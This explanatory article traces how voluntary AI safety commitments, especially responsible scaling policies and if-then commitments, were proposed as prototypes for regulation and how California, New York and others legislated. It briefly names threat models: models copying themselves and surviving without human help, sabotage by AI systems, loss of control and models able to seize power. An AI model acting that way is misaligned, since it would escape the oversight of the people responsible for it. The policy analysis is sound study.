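# Voluntary AI safety commitments as prototypes for regulation

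## What does it mean to call a voluntary commitment a prototype for regulation?

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise by a company that no law requires it to make or keep. In debates about AI regulation, calling such a commitment a prototype means that companies test and improve the practice, and governments then use it in writing rules. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, used the term in November 2023 at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. He said that responsible scaling policies (RSPs), one kind of voluntary commitment, were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". Anthropic had published its own RSP six weeks earlier.

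A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a company's policy for managing catastrophic risks from its AI models. The idea came from METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals that tests models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes an RSP as a statement of how capable a model the developer can handle safely with its current protections, and of the conditions under which deploying models or making them more capable would be too dangerous. In METR's view, a good RSP would specify which observations signal danger, what protections are needed, how testing will be done, what the company will do if protections lag behind (including pausing), and how others can verify that it is keeping its word. METR also helped Anthropic write its policy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*.

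### How the first policy worked

RSPs consist of if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, with a delay if they are not ready. (Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR frame RSPs, later made the term central to a paper for the Carnegie Endowment.) Amodei justified this structure by saying that the general improvement of models is predictable, but that it is very hard to predict when a model will acquire a particular skill, such as the ability to build biological weapons. He compared this to a car industry in which any new car might turn out to have a dangerous power, such as supersonic speed. A company in that position has to test often and decide beforehand how it will respond to the results.

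METR also saw a political advantage in a conditional promise to halt development only if tests find dangerous capabilities. People who want a moratorium on AI development and people who think it is too early to worry could both accept such a promise, provided the tests were accurate enough. METR warned that the science of such testing was very new.

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) organized its if-then commitments by AI Safety Level (ASL). Each ASL is a numbered set of safeguards, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. The levels are loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. The policy covered only catastrophic risks, such as an AI model directly causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

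ASL-1 is for systems that plainly pose no such risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2, where Anthropic placed its 2023 models, is for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to be useful to an attacker or provide little that a search engine could not. A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help, which Anthropic defined as a 50 per cent success rate on a list of tasks. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

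Anthropic promised that before training an ASL-3 model, it would protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) well enough that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal them and states could do so only at significant expense. It would then release the model only if world-class experts had attacked it and failed to extract information that significantly enabled catastrophic misuse.

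Anthropic would test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in method. It aimed for the tests to trigger early, with a sixfold margin before the danger point. If a test triggered before the security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training and examine whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would write new tests and amend the policy before continuing. If the model was in fact close to the next level, Anthropic would not resume training until it had defined that level and put in place the security measures it required.

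### Who could enforce or change it

Anthropic gave no outside authority the power to enforce any of this. A designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, would make sure that the company carried out its commitments and would report every quarter to the board of directors and to a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board had to consult the Trust before changing the policy but did not need its consent.

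The Trust consists of five people with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* sets out an arrangement in which the Trust elects a growing share of the board, and was to elect a majority within four years. This gives it indirect power over the people who decide on the policy. But Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, including Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the intellectual content of RSPs. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. A reviewer of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concluded that the Trust would not provide a meaningful check in practice. This is one reader's judgement, based on the legal design rather than on a case in which the Trust and the company disagreed.

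Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible.

### What Amodei proposed at the summit

Amodei told the summit that he did not want Anthropic's RSP "literally written into laws". He called it a first attempt at a difficult problem and almost certainly imperfect. He expected Anthropic to learn from carrying it out and other companies to refine the general idea. Meanwhile, governments could turn the best elements of each company's policy into "well-crafted testing and auditing regimes with accountability and oversight". He hoped for a "race to the top" in which companies and countries would build on one another's ideas.

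So the prototype was the general method of testing for dangerous capabilities and tying safeguards to the results, and the thresholds were open to revision. "In parallel" means that governments need not wait until companies have finished experimenting. But Amodei named no statute, agency or deadline, and did not specify which elements of an RSP a law should contain.

On 26 October 2023, a week before the summit, METR edited its page because some readers feared that it would seem to recommend RSPs in place of regulation. The edited text describes voluntary commitments as insufficient to contain the risks, and RSPs as a "testbed" for later rules. METR also thought that laws should not simply copy RSPs, since outsiders would probably want higher standards than developers had set for themselves. Days after the summit, Anthropic's *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023)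 likewise described the company's RSP as a prototype for potential regulation, "though crucially, not as an alternative to regulation".

Anthropic's earlier statements were more modest. When it announced the policy in September, it hoped only to give policymakers "useful inspiration". *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which describes the company's practices in response to the British government's interest in the subject, says that Anthropic would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies, but does not ask for a law requiring them to.

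Governments had begun to write their own versions. In October 2023 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a list of best practices for responsible capability scaling. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* compared Anthropic's policy with that guidance and judged it a commendable first step that needed improvement on several important practices. This fits Amodei's description of a first attempt, although the British guidance was not binding.

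### From "exportable" policy to proposals for law

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which replaced the company's earlier policy that October, says that the company's approach to risk should be proportional, iterative and exportable. "Exportable" meant that Anthropic would try to show that a company can combine safety with innovation, and would share its method so that the rest of the industry would adopt it as a standard. Anthropic hoped that the policy would serve first as a prototype for other companies and would also "potentially, inform regulators about possible best practices". It expected any insights for regulation to come "in the long term". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept this passage, and the company still used the word "exportable" on its policy page after it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

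Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, a second text from October 2024, is more urgent. It urges governments to act within eighteen months, repeats the prototype line almost word for word, and names three elements of effective regulation: transparency, incentives for better practice, and simplicity and focus.

For transparency, Anthropic wanted the law to require companies to have and publish RSP-like policies that describe in general terms their capability thresholds (the levels of dangerous ability at which stricter safeguards apply) and their safeguards. Companies would also have to publish risk evaluations of each new generation of models, and there should be "some mechanism" to verify their statements. Anthropic wanted these rules because, as it acknowledged, the public and lawmakers had no way to verify whether any AI company was following its RSP or what its tests had found.

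Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reported that the company's review of the first year had found a few lapses, including a set of evaluations completed three days late, and that all of them posed minimal risk. Outsiders had to take both the list and the risk assessment on trust. The new policy promised a third-party review about once a year, but it would check whether Anthropic had followed its main procedures, not whether the results were safe.

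Anthropic argued for incentives as well as transparency because a company could meet a publication requirement by declaring very weak practices. It listed several remedies. Regulators could name the dangers an RSP must address and leave the details to companies, subject to some standard of reasonableness. They could specify the standards an RSP must meet. Or they could compare companies' policies and hold to account any company that fell obviously below the best practice of the others. These options differ greatly in strictness, and Anthropic did not choose between them, saying it was "uncertain about the exact mechanism" and insisting only that it be flexible.

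The demand for simplicity and focus applies to lawmakers rather than companies. Anthropic wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible", easy to understand, and free of burdens unrelated to catastrophic risk. It feared that people would come to associate preventing catastrophes with illogical rules. This demand conflicts somewhat with the wish for effective safeguards, because a regulator that specifies what counts as adequate security for a dangerous model will need a fairly detailed rulebook.

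### Three duties that a law could copy

An RSP could be a prototype for quite different laws, depending on which part the legislature copies. The law could require companies to have and publish a policy, to apply particular safeguards, or to stop when those safeguards are missing. A publication duty is the easiest to write, but a company with a poor policy can comply with it. A safeguards duty requires somebody other than the company to decide what is good enough. A stopping duty goes further, since an authority must be able to hold back a product or a training run based on test results. In Anthropic's first RSP, the promise to stop gave the promise of safeguards its force, because the company could not go on to more dangerous models until the protections were ready.

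| Document | Publish a policy | Apply safeguards | Stop if safeguards are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first RSP (September 2023) | Company promise only | Company promise only | Company promise only |
| METR, on RSPs (edited October 2023) | No specific legal duty | Future rules to match protections to capabilities | Future rules to restrict models until protections improve |
| Amodei's summit speech (November 2023) | Testing and auditing regimes, details open | Not specified | Not specified |
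| Anthropic, second RSP (October 2024) | Company promise only | Company promise only | Company promise only |
| Anthropic, on targeted regulation (October 2024) | Legal duty, with verification | Legal incentives, mechanism open | No legal duty named |

METR came closest to asking for a legal duty to stop. It favoured rules, eventually including state and national regulation, under which developers must test their systems and authorities restrict them where nothing else would contain the risk. Anthropic's most detailed proposal of the period was firm about publication but vague about safeguards, and it only hinted at a duty to stop. In reply to the objection that regulation slows innovation, Anthropic argued that the RSP approach would quickly identify models incapable of catastrophe and spare them "further delays", which implies that other models might be delayed.

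The second RSP also added qualifications to Anthropic's own promise to stop. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic could first use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some responses or storing the weights on an isolated network. It would withdraw the model or delete the weights only if these measures failed, and it expected to do so rarely. It would still pause training of equally or more capable models until the ASL-3 security measures were in place.

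A footnote in Anthropic's policy contained an escape clause, which lets a company stop following a commitment if less careful rivals are pulling ahead. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk for the world. It would then acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. METR had recommended a similar provision in 2023. Both texts therefore treat a rival's refusal to stop as a problem for governments, which no single company's policy can solve.

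### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's main competitors published similar frameworks but did not give them the same role. Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that under the Preparedness Framework of December 2023, OpenAI would score each risk as low, medium, high or critical, deploy only models that scored medium or below, and stop developing a model if it could not bring the risk below critical. In the framework, OpenAI acknowledged the organisations that had published RSPs and encouraged "others in the industry", rather than legislators, to adopt similar approaches.

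Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), which presented the framework as the company's approach to analysing and mitigating future risks. A few days later, Google DeepMind (2024) argued that governments need evaluations to inform their decisions about AI, and called for a common international approach to governance. This is a case for shared evidence, and it links voluntary commitments to law less closely than Amodei's does.

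OpenAI did support regulation in other documents. *Frontier AI regulation*, a July 2023 paper on its website, calls industry self-regulation "an important first step" and says government intervention is necessary to create standards and ensure compliance. By May 2026, law was also influencing company policy, and OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices met legal requirements in California and the European Union. That September, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, came close to the prototype argument in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules and described a company-led system for monitoring models and reporting incidents of misalignment, which he hoped would "help inform broader federal policy and reporting requirements".

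## How are commitments without enforcement supposed to lead to law?

Holden Karnofsky's paper *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* gives the fullest account of how voluntary commitments might become law. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published it in September 2024. In Karnofsky's account, companies promise particular safeguards before dangerous abilities appear and test which promises are practical. Regulators can then enforce the ones that work.

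Karnofsky had a stake in the subject. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. In 2023 he worked with METR to define RSPs and argue for them publicly, and he privately encouraged companies to adopt them. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic to work on its RSP, as Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*.

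The Carnegie Endowment (2024) printed Karnofsky's disclosure with the paper, which says that he is married to Anthropic's president, Dario Amodei's sister, and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. When he announced his move there in April 2024, in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, a reader asked about this conflict of interest. Karnofsky replied that his wife had no immediate plan to give up all her shares, and that he could not claim to be impartial even if she did. He added that the policies he advocated would almost always lower the value of those shares, if they affected it at all. This is plausible if the alternative is no rules, but some of his critics wanted an immediate halt to AI development, which would have cost Anthropic far more.

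### A worked example

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. He thought the best models of 2024 probably could not do this, but later ones might quickly gain the ability.

He calls such an ability a "tripwire". A model would cross this one if its advice gave a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes he suggests the person would probably have a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A "substantial" chance might be anything above 10 per cent. He does not specify how much damage would count as catastrophic.

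If a model crosses the tripwire, the developer may release it only in a form that would reliably keep a determined user from extracting such advice. The developer must also store the model where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, because anyone who has them can remove the model's training to refuse. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can. In practice, it would probably have to pause development once tests showed a model approaching the tripwire.

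A company that adopts this promise has to solve several problems that a regulator would otherwise be the first to face, such as how to test for the ability. The ideal experiment would compare novices who have the model with novices who do not, but nobody can ask volunteers to make a real weapon. Harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty are a reasonable substitute, but they are slow and expensive. Most testers in 2024 therefore used written questions, which are much easier than the real task. A model that fails them is unlikely to be a capable adviser, but passing them does not show that a model is dangerous.

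The results can also understate or overstate a model's abilities. A model may do badly because the testers prompted it poorly, or do well because it has memorised similar questions. Karnofsky therefore recommends that skilled staff try to get the model's best possible performance, and that safeguards take effect some way before the model reaches the tripwire. A regulator could learn from companies' experience how large that margin should be and how much effort an adequate test requires.

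The safeguards raise similar questions. A company can have experts attack its protections, as Anthropic promised to do in its first RSP. It can also use guidelines from RAND, a research organisation, on protecting model weights from different kinds of thief. By 2024 companies had made different choices. OpenAI based its "high" risk level on a user with basic training in a relevant field, slightly more than Karnofsky assumed. Google DeepMind listed dangerous abilities and possible safeguards, but left decisions about which safeguards to apply to which abilities to be made case by case.

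Regulators can learn from voluntary commitments only if companies disclose what they tried, including what failed. Karnofsky mentions ongoing experiments in which human experts stand in for a future model, but says the details cannot be made public. Governments would therefore need confidential access to get at least some of the most useful knowledge.

### Why companies might act without penalties

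The Carnegie paper relies on four mechanisms, none of which needs a fine or a court order to begin working.

Companies can try out a practice before governments write it into law. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, December 2024) compares early commitments to a "minimum viable product", a rough first version that a technology company releases in order to improve it. A company can revise its policy as often as it likes, whereas every change to a statute requires a new political battle, and an agency, once created, is hard to abolish. Penalties might even hinder this experimentation, since a company that could be fined for a failed experiment would have reason to promise less.

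This mechanism fails unless companies revise their policies at least as fast as the models improve. In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (2023), Siméon Campos, who was working on AI standards in European and international bodies, asked for evidence that any industry had raised its ambitions in this way within five years. Campos could think only of fields such as aviation, where improvement took decades and followed crashes. Karnofsky himself noted in December 2024 that companies had published few revisions and that many had no if-then commitments.

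The conditional form also makes agreement easier between people who disagree about when danger will come, as METR had argued. Sceptics can accept the promise voluntarily because they expect it to require little more than testing. But the disagreement may return when a test gives an alarming result and the promise becomes burdensome. Karnofsky concedes that testers will probably never rule out a dangerous ability completely, so people can still dispute whether a model has reached the threshold.

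A commitment also helps a company to plan. If it estimates when models will have the tripwire ability, it can work out the staff and security it will need by then. The public target acts as a forcing function, pushing the company to put money and people into safety work it might otherwise postpone. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic's statement that its security, red-teaming and other teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to be ready for ASL-3 models. This evidence comes from the company itself and shows effort rather than results. The company also sets the target and can move it, or leave the hardest part undefined, as Anthropic did with ASL-4.

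In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), a dialogue on LessWrong, Oliver Habryka and Ryan Greenblatt called the missing ASL-4 tests and safeguards in Anthropic's policy an IOU. Both gave Anthropic a roughly 60 per cent chance of producing the tests and some specific safeguards within two years, provided no model reached ASL-3 first. Habryka, the more sceptical of the two, worried about the other 40 per cent, in which the policy persuades people to stop pressing Anthropic and then "never really materializes".

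The last mechanism is the race to the top, which Amodei also invoked at Bletchley Park. Karnofsky reasons that if companies can develop powerful models only with strong safeguards, they will start to compete on safeguards. Published policies would help, because outsiders could compare them and embarrass companies that lag behind. But without enforcement, a company can still develop a powerful model with weak safeguards, and it may gain more customers by being early than by being careful. Rivals can also copy the format of a good policy and leave out the demanding parts.

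Testing and agreement lead most directly to law because they give a legislature procedures that work and a coalition that may vote for them. METR also expected in 2023 that regulators could hire the people who had carried out RSPs. Planning and competition mainly reduce risk inside companies, although a company that has already paid for safeguards may be more willing to see a law impose the same cost on its rivals.

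Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the company's RSP, was more explicit about this last political step in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). Hubinger wrote that when 80 per cent of companies in an industry have committed to safety standards and 20 per cent are "charging ahead recklessly", governments are very good at dealing with the situation because the solution is obvious. The post says voluntary commitments have historically been one of the most effective ways to shape regulation, but gives no examples.

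### From promises to standards to regulation

In 2023, METR hoped that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong responsible scaling policy within a few months. Outsiders would then compare and criticise the policies while the developers gained experience. Eventually, several companies would have field-tested practices that regulators could draw on, though METR set no date for regulation.

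Karnofsky offered an example timeline a year later. For the first one to two years, more companies would publish if-then commitments, and governments and civil society groups might publish their own versions. Government AI safety institutes could advise on where to set the tripwires. Companies with existing commitments would put them into practice and improve them. After that, the emphasis would move to formal industry standards, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and to third-party audits. Once practices were mature enough for formal standards, "imaginably as soon as two or so years from now", policymakers could base regulations on commitments that had proved practical.

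By September 2026, two years after publication, California and the European Union already had binding requirements for AI developers. Karnofsky's timeline describes what governments could do once the practices are ready, but it does not oblige them to act.

In 2024 he thought it was probably too early for governments to prescribe particular if-then commitments. He expected that many of the current tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning, and a law based on them would be hard to correct. Until then, he wanted policymakers to give companies incentives to write their own commitments, and to ask them in hearings and letters where their tripwires were. His *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposed six abilities that might warrant such commitments.

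In the article that compared commitments to a minimum viable product, Karnofsky gave lawmakers some intermediate options:

- Laws could require companies to publish risk management practices with certain general features, such as third-party audits, and leave the details to the companies.
- Governments could create expert institutes with limited powers, and extend or reduce those powers later according to the credibility the institutes earned.
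- Legislatures could set out in general terms which lawsuits people may bring over actual or imminent harm, and let courts judge each case.

So his argument for waiting applied to detailed technical rules and did not rule out early legislation of other kinds. The schedule could still be too slow. In October 2023 he put the chance of transformative AI within a few years at more than 10 per cent, and the Carnegie paper warns against assuming that if-then commitments will be ready in time if progress is that fast.

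### What voluntary promises cannot do

Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from "racing toward large commercial opportunities". Any given AI capability also becomes cheaper to build over time, so more developers can build it and it is less likely that all of them will follow the same practices. He concluded that the approach would eventually need regulation and probably international coordination, and that governments should regulate AI developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves.

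He also limited if-then commitments to dangers that a developer can identify in advance and prevent. They do little about harm that builds up through many small incidents, and they may miss a catastrophe that nobody has thought of, although strong security for model weights would help against many threats. Models with publicly released weights are harder to address because anyone can remove their safeguards. A strict commitment might therefore forbid their release, and Karnofsky left open whether the benefits of openness would sometimes outweigh the risk.

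Uneven enforcement may also leave the most advanced models with careless developers, if they continue while careful ones stop. Karnofsky proposes an escape clause for early commitments. In its short version, a company may stop following its commitments if an actor that does not follow them is close to building more capable models.

METR's 2023 version sets more conditions than Karnofsky's short version, under which a company could abandon its promises merely because a rival was about to overtake it. Karnofsky refers readers to METR for detailed wording. In METR's version, the developer must believe that the risks from others' continued work are unacceptably high, and must have exhausted other ways of reducing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It may then continue in some scenarios, while working with governments on immediate limits that would bind every developer, including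 itself. It must also tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is using the clause and that its own work is no longer safe, so using the clause also warns governments of the danger.

Campos called this provision the "white knight clause" and argued that it destroys the commitment, because every AI company regards itself as one of the good ones. Campos also did not expect the duty to inform the authorities to deter much, since the clause would apply only when governments had already failed to act. Karnofsky answered in 2024 that the situation was "hopefully not imminent", because a small number of developers interested in if-then commitments would probably build the most capable models of the next generation. This answer only postpones the problem. A law binding all the leading developers in a country would remove much of the need for the clause there, but competition from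 abroad would remain.

### The 2023 dispute over a pause

RSPs divided people worried about AI almost as soon as the policies appeared. Some wanted an immediate stop to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, and others wanted binding rules at once. Both groups feared that RSPs would relieve the pressure on companies and governments.

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023) accused many people in AI safety of lying by publicly promoting RSPs while privately believing that AGI development should stop. As a result, they wrote, people kept telling Leahy and Alfour that they were in a minority and that there was an acceptable way to continue. They also accused Amodei of using Anthropic's RSP to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position. One reader objected that someone who wants a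 $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 without lying, so long as they do not hide their preference.

Joe Collman, quoted in the newsletter *AI #35*, made a milder version of the complaint. He wanted everyone with significant influence on policy to know that many experts considered a stop the ideal solution, and that the only arguments against it were about whether it was achievable. He thought a stop was much less likely if they never heard this.

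Campos was more concerned about the content of future laws. Unlike risk management in the nuclear industry, RSPs did not state how probable a catastrophe would have to be before a company stopped. Policymakers would therefore struggle to tell a strong policy from a weak one. Companies would push for the weak one, and governments might lock it into law with little time left to correct it. Campos proposed renaming RSPs "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and adding a warning that they were not a recommendation for public policy.

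Karnofsky replied to concerns of this kind in *We're Not Ready* (2023), published three days after Leahy and Alfour's post. He said that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation and possibly lasting decades, on making general AI systems more capable and on building more of the hardware used to train them. But few people shared those views, and he feared that a campaign for a pause would produce a partial one. Research might move to other countries, or progress might jump when a temporary ban on large training runs ended. He thought, without much confidence, that a moratorium passed by the US Congress with broad public support would probably be good, and that one imposed by an executive order the next president was likely to cancel would be bad.

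He thought a conditional pause was a better basis for a coalition, whose members could make the conditions stricter later. He also addressed the fear that governments would adopt RSPs in place of stronger rules. If there was strong political support for going further than companies wanted, he argued, legislators would treat the industry's practices as a minimum, and without that support, industry standards that included conditional pauses were better than none.

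This reply takes the level of political support as given, but the critics argued that RSPs could lower it by persuading politicians that companies were already handling the problem. Paul Christiano addressed that possibility more directly in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He wrote that he would have significant reservations about RSPs if he thought they made regulation harder. He expected them to make it easier, because they would give governments information and make serious precautions seem legitimate. He acknowledged that he was not a policy expert and was relying partly on his impression of what more experienced people believed.

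Hubinger argued that advocates of a pause were asking for something too vague. Anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and could campaign to have that condition written into RSPs. Hubinger hoped that companies would first commit to stop at certain levels of ability, and that governments would then use those commitments as the basis for "hard regulation". Eventually the law would forbid developers to go beyond models that might be able to seize power until they understood such models well enough to show that the models were safe. If the science was not ready, development would stop. Early successes would also help, since politicians who win one vote find it easier to win the next.

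In a comment under Campos's post, a defender of RSPs attributed much of the disagreement to timing. If AI develops so fast that governments get only one chance to legislate, a weak first law would be a disaster. The commenter expected many chances, because AI's growing economic importance would keep bringing the subject back to legislatures. The commenter also thought an early law would make a stricter one easier to pass.

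At the start of 2025, a reviewer of Hubinger's post found it mostly reasonable in retrospect but thought its plan looked worse than before. The reviewer saw no likely way to get 80 per cent of companies to adopt reasonable RSPs if powerful AI came soon, and doubted that the United States would enforce them through lasting regulation even if the companies did. The reviewer thought "pauses done right" might describe RSPs imposed by international regulation, but not voluntary ones. Hubinger replied that government action had always been the plan's second step.

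## What binding rules have Amodei and Clark asked for, and what has become law?

Amodei's first request to Congress was also one of his strictest. In July 2023, Anthropic and six other AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models. A few days later, and two months before Anthropic published its first RSP, Amodei (2023) suggested to a Senate subcommittee, in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, that Congress could make such tests compulsory for all models. He added that Congress could also require models to pass them "according to certain standards before deployment", which would in effect create a power to block releases.

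Amodei compared future AI models to cars and airplanes, which are useful but can kill people if they are badly designed. He wanted tests at regular points during training as well as before release, and proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, oversee them. National security risks would come first, but the tests might also cover bias, privacy and copyright, a much wider scope than in Anthropic's later proposals. He accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

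In his spoken statement, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he added that third parties and government security experts should carry out some of the tests. He also said that the science of testing AI was at an early stage and needed public money. Anthropic made a similar request that year in *Charting a Path to AI Accountability*, which asked for a law making external red teaming, in which outsiders try to provoke dangerous behaviour, a condition of releasing advanced systems, once good red-teaming services existed.

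Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy, addressed the United Nations Security Council a week before Amodei's hearing. He told the council that governments could not leave AI development "solely to private-sector actors", according to the United Nations summary. Down To Earth's *We cannot leave AI safety in hands of tech giants* reported that he wanted the international community to develop ways of testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, misuses and flaws, and to think carefully about how to hold developers accountable. *AI Safety and Corporate Power* (Clark, 2023), published on his website, names safety and the political power created by AI development as the two central issues. Clark did not propose that governments be able to block a release.

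Anthropic argued for outside testing in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (March 2024). It wanted industry, government and universities to help design a testing regime for the most computationally intensive systems. The tests would be narrow enough not to put small companies at a disadvantage, and countries could agree to recognise one another's results.

### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have made much of this binding. Developers of the most expensive models would have had to test them, write and follow a safety protocol, publish a version of it, and submit to outside audits. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The state's attorney general could have sued them before any harm occurred, which would have given the state a limited power to block releases.

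In a letter that July, Anthropic said it would support the bill only if the legislature amended it. Anthropic wanted to remove most enforcement before harm occurs and instead make companies liable if their models caused a catastrophe. A court would consider the quality of a company's safety protocol in deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. Anthropic also wanted to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models. Wiener accepted many of the changes. In August, Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

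Some AI safety advocates thought Anthropic had weakened the most important part of the bill, the state's power to act before a disaster. Defenders replied that the second letter helped the bill when OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and that Anthropic had objected to rigid rules, not to regulation itself. The letters fit both readings, but a year earlier Amodei had asked Congress for tests that models must pass before release, which would have restricted developers more than the state lawsuits Anthropic now objected to.

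Looking back on SB 1047 in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained his "mixed feelings" about the bill by citing Anthropic's experience with its RSP. When the company set itself a fixed list of safety requirements, some that mattered little could take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort, while the list missed some of the biggest risks. Such mistakes are harder to correct in a statute. Anthropic's experience with the RSP as a prototype for regulation was therefore a reason to delay detailed rules.

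In November 2024, after the veto, Amodei still said that testing should become mandatory, but that lawmakers had to be careful about how they required it. He was speaking at a gathering of government AI safety institutes in San Francisco. His position was firmer than that of Anthropic's "The case for targeted regulation", which had left the mechanism open a month earlier.

### The turn to transparency

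In 2025 the requests became narrower. Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and in June Amodei argued against it in *The New York Times* and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. The standard would require developers to publish how they test their models for serious risks and what they do about those risks, but it would not give the government power to stop a release.

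Anthropic set out the federal proposal in more detail that year. The largest developers would have to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a system card summarising the model's tests and safeguards. Lying about compliance with the framework would be illegal, as would punishing employees who reported violations. Companies would still decide the technical content, so the law would mostly enforce honesty.

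Clark asked for even less before a House committee the same month. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) asked Congress to fund testing at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit within NIST, but did not ask it to make any tests mandatory. He welcomed CAISI's voluntary agreements with companies and wrote that under Anthropic's own agreement, the company "retains full autonomy over when and whether to release AI systems".

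Representative Haley Stevens asked Clark in writing how Congress could "require or incentivize" safety evaluations of foreign models, and whether it should consider licensing for open-source ones. In *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) replied that Congress should strengthen CAISI, and said in another answer that it should authorise the centre permanently. He recommended tighter export controls on chips but did not take up the suggestion of licensing. The hearing was about competition with China, which may explain some of the emphasis.

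### SB 53 and the law's separate framework

Two days before Clark submitted those answers, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt at a California law. Clark said Anthropic would prefer a federal standard, but that without one the bill was a "solid blueprint" for AI governance. Newsom signed the bill that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 is a transparency law, meaning that it makes developers publish safety policies and test results without prescribing particular safeguards. Anthropic (2025) summarised its main duties for large developers of the most powerful models:

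- They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.
- Before deploying a powerful new model, they must publish a report on its risks and on what they did to follow the framework.
- They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and confidentially give it summaries of risk assessments for models they use internally.
- They must protect whistleblowers, and they face fines if they break the commitments in their frameworks.

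The last duty does most to turn a voluntary commitment into law, because the state can penalise a company for failing to do what it promised, though it does not decide what the company should promise. Anthropic acknowledged that the requirements would formalise practices that it, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft already followed. It had made the same point in its comments on a draft report by a California expert group, whose recommendations Wiener drew on, and named its RSP as an example of a practice the recommendations already reflected.

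Anthropic argued that a law would be useful even if leading companies were already doing these things, because competition could tempt them to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes as models became more powerful. It later wrote that SB 53 ensured companies could not abandon their commitments "quietly". Under the law, a developer may still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and justify any material change within 30 days.

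Anthropic also kept its RSP voluntary and published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for California to enforce. The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control over them. Anthropic separated the two so that the RSP could describe what it believes best practice should be, even where this goes beyond the law or differs from it.

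This arrangement suits the idea of a prototype, because Anthropic can keep experimenting in the voluntary document, the RSP, while the other document meets its legal duties. It also means that promises found only in the RSP, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026, do not carry SB 53's penalties.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating changes, closely resembles SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Anthropic supported the RAISE Act and, in 2026, Illinois's SB 315.

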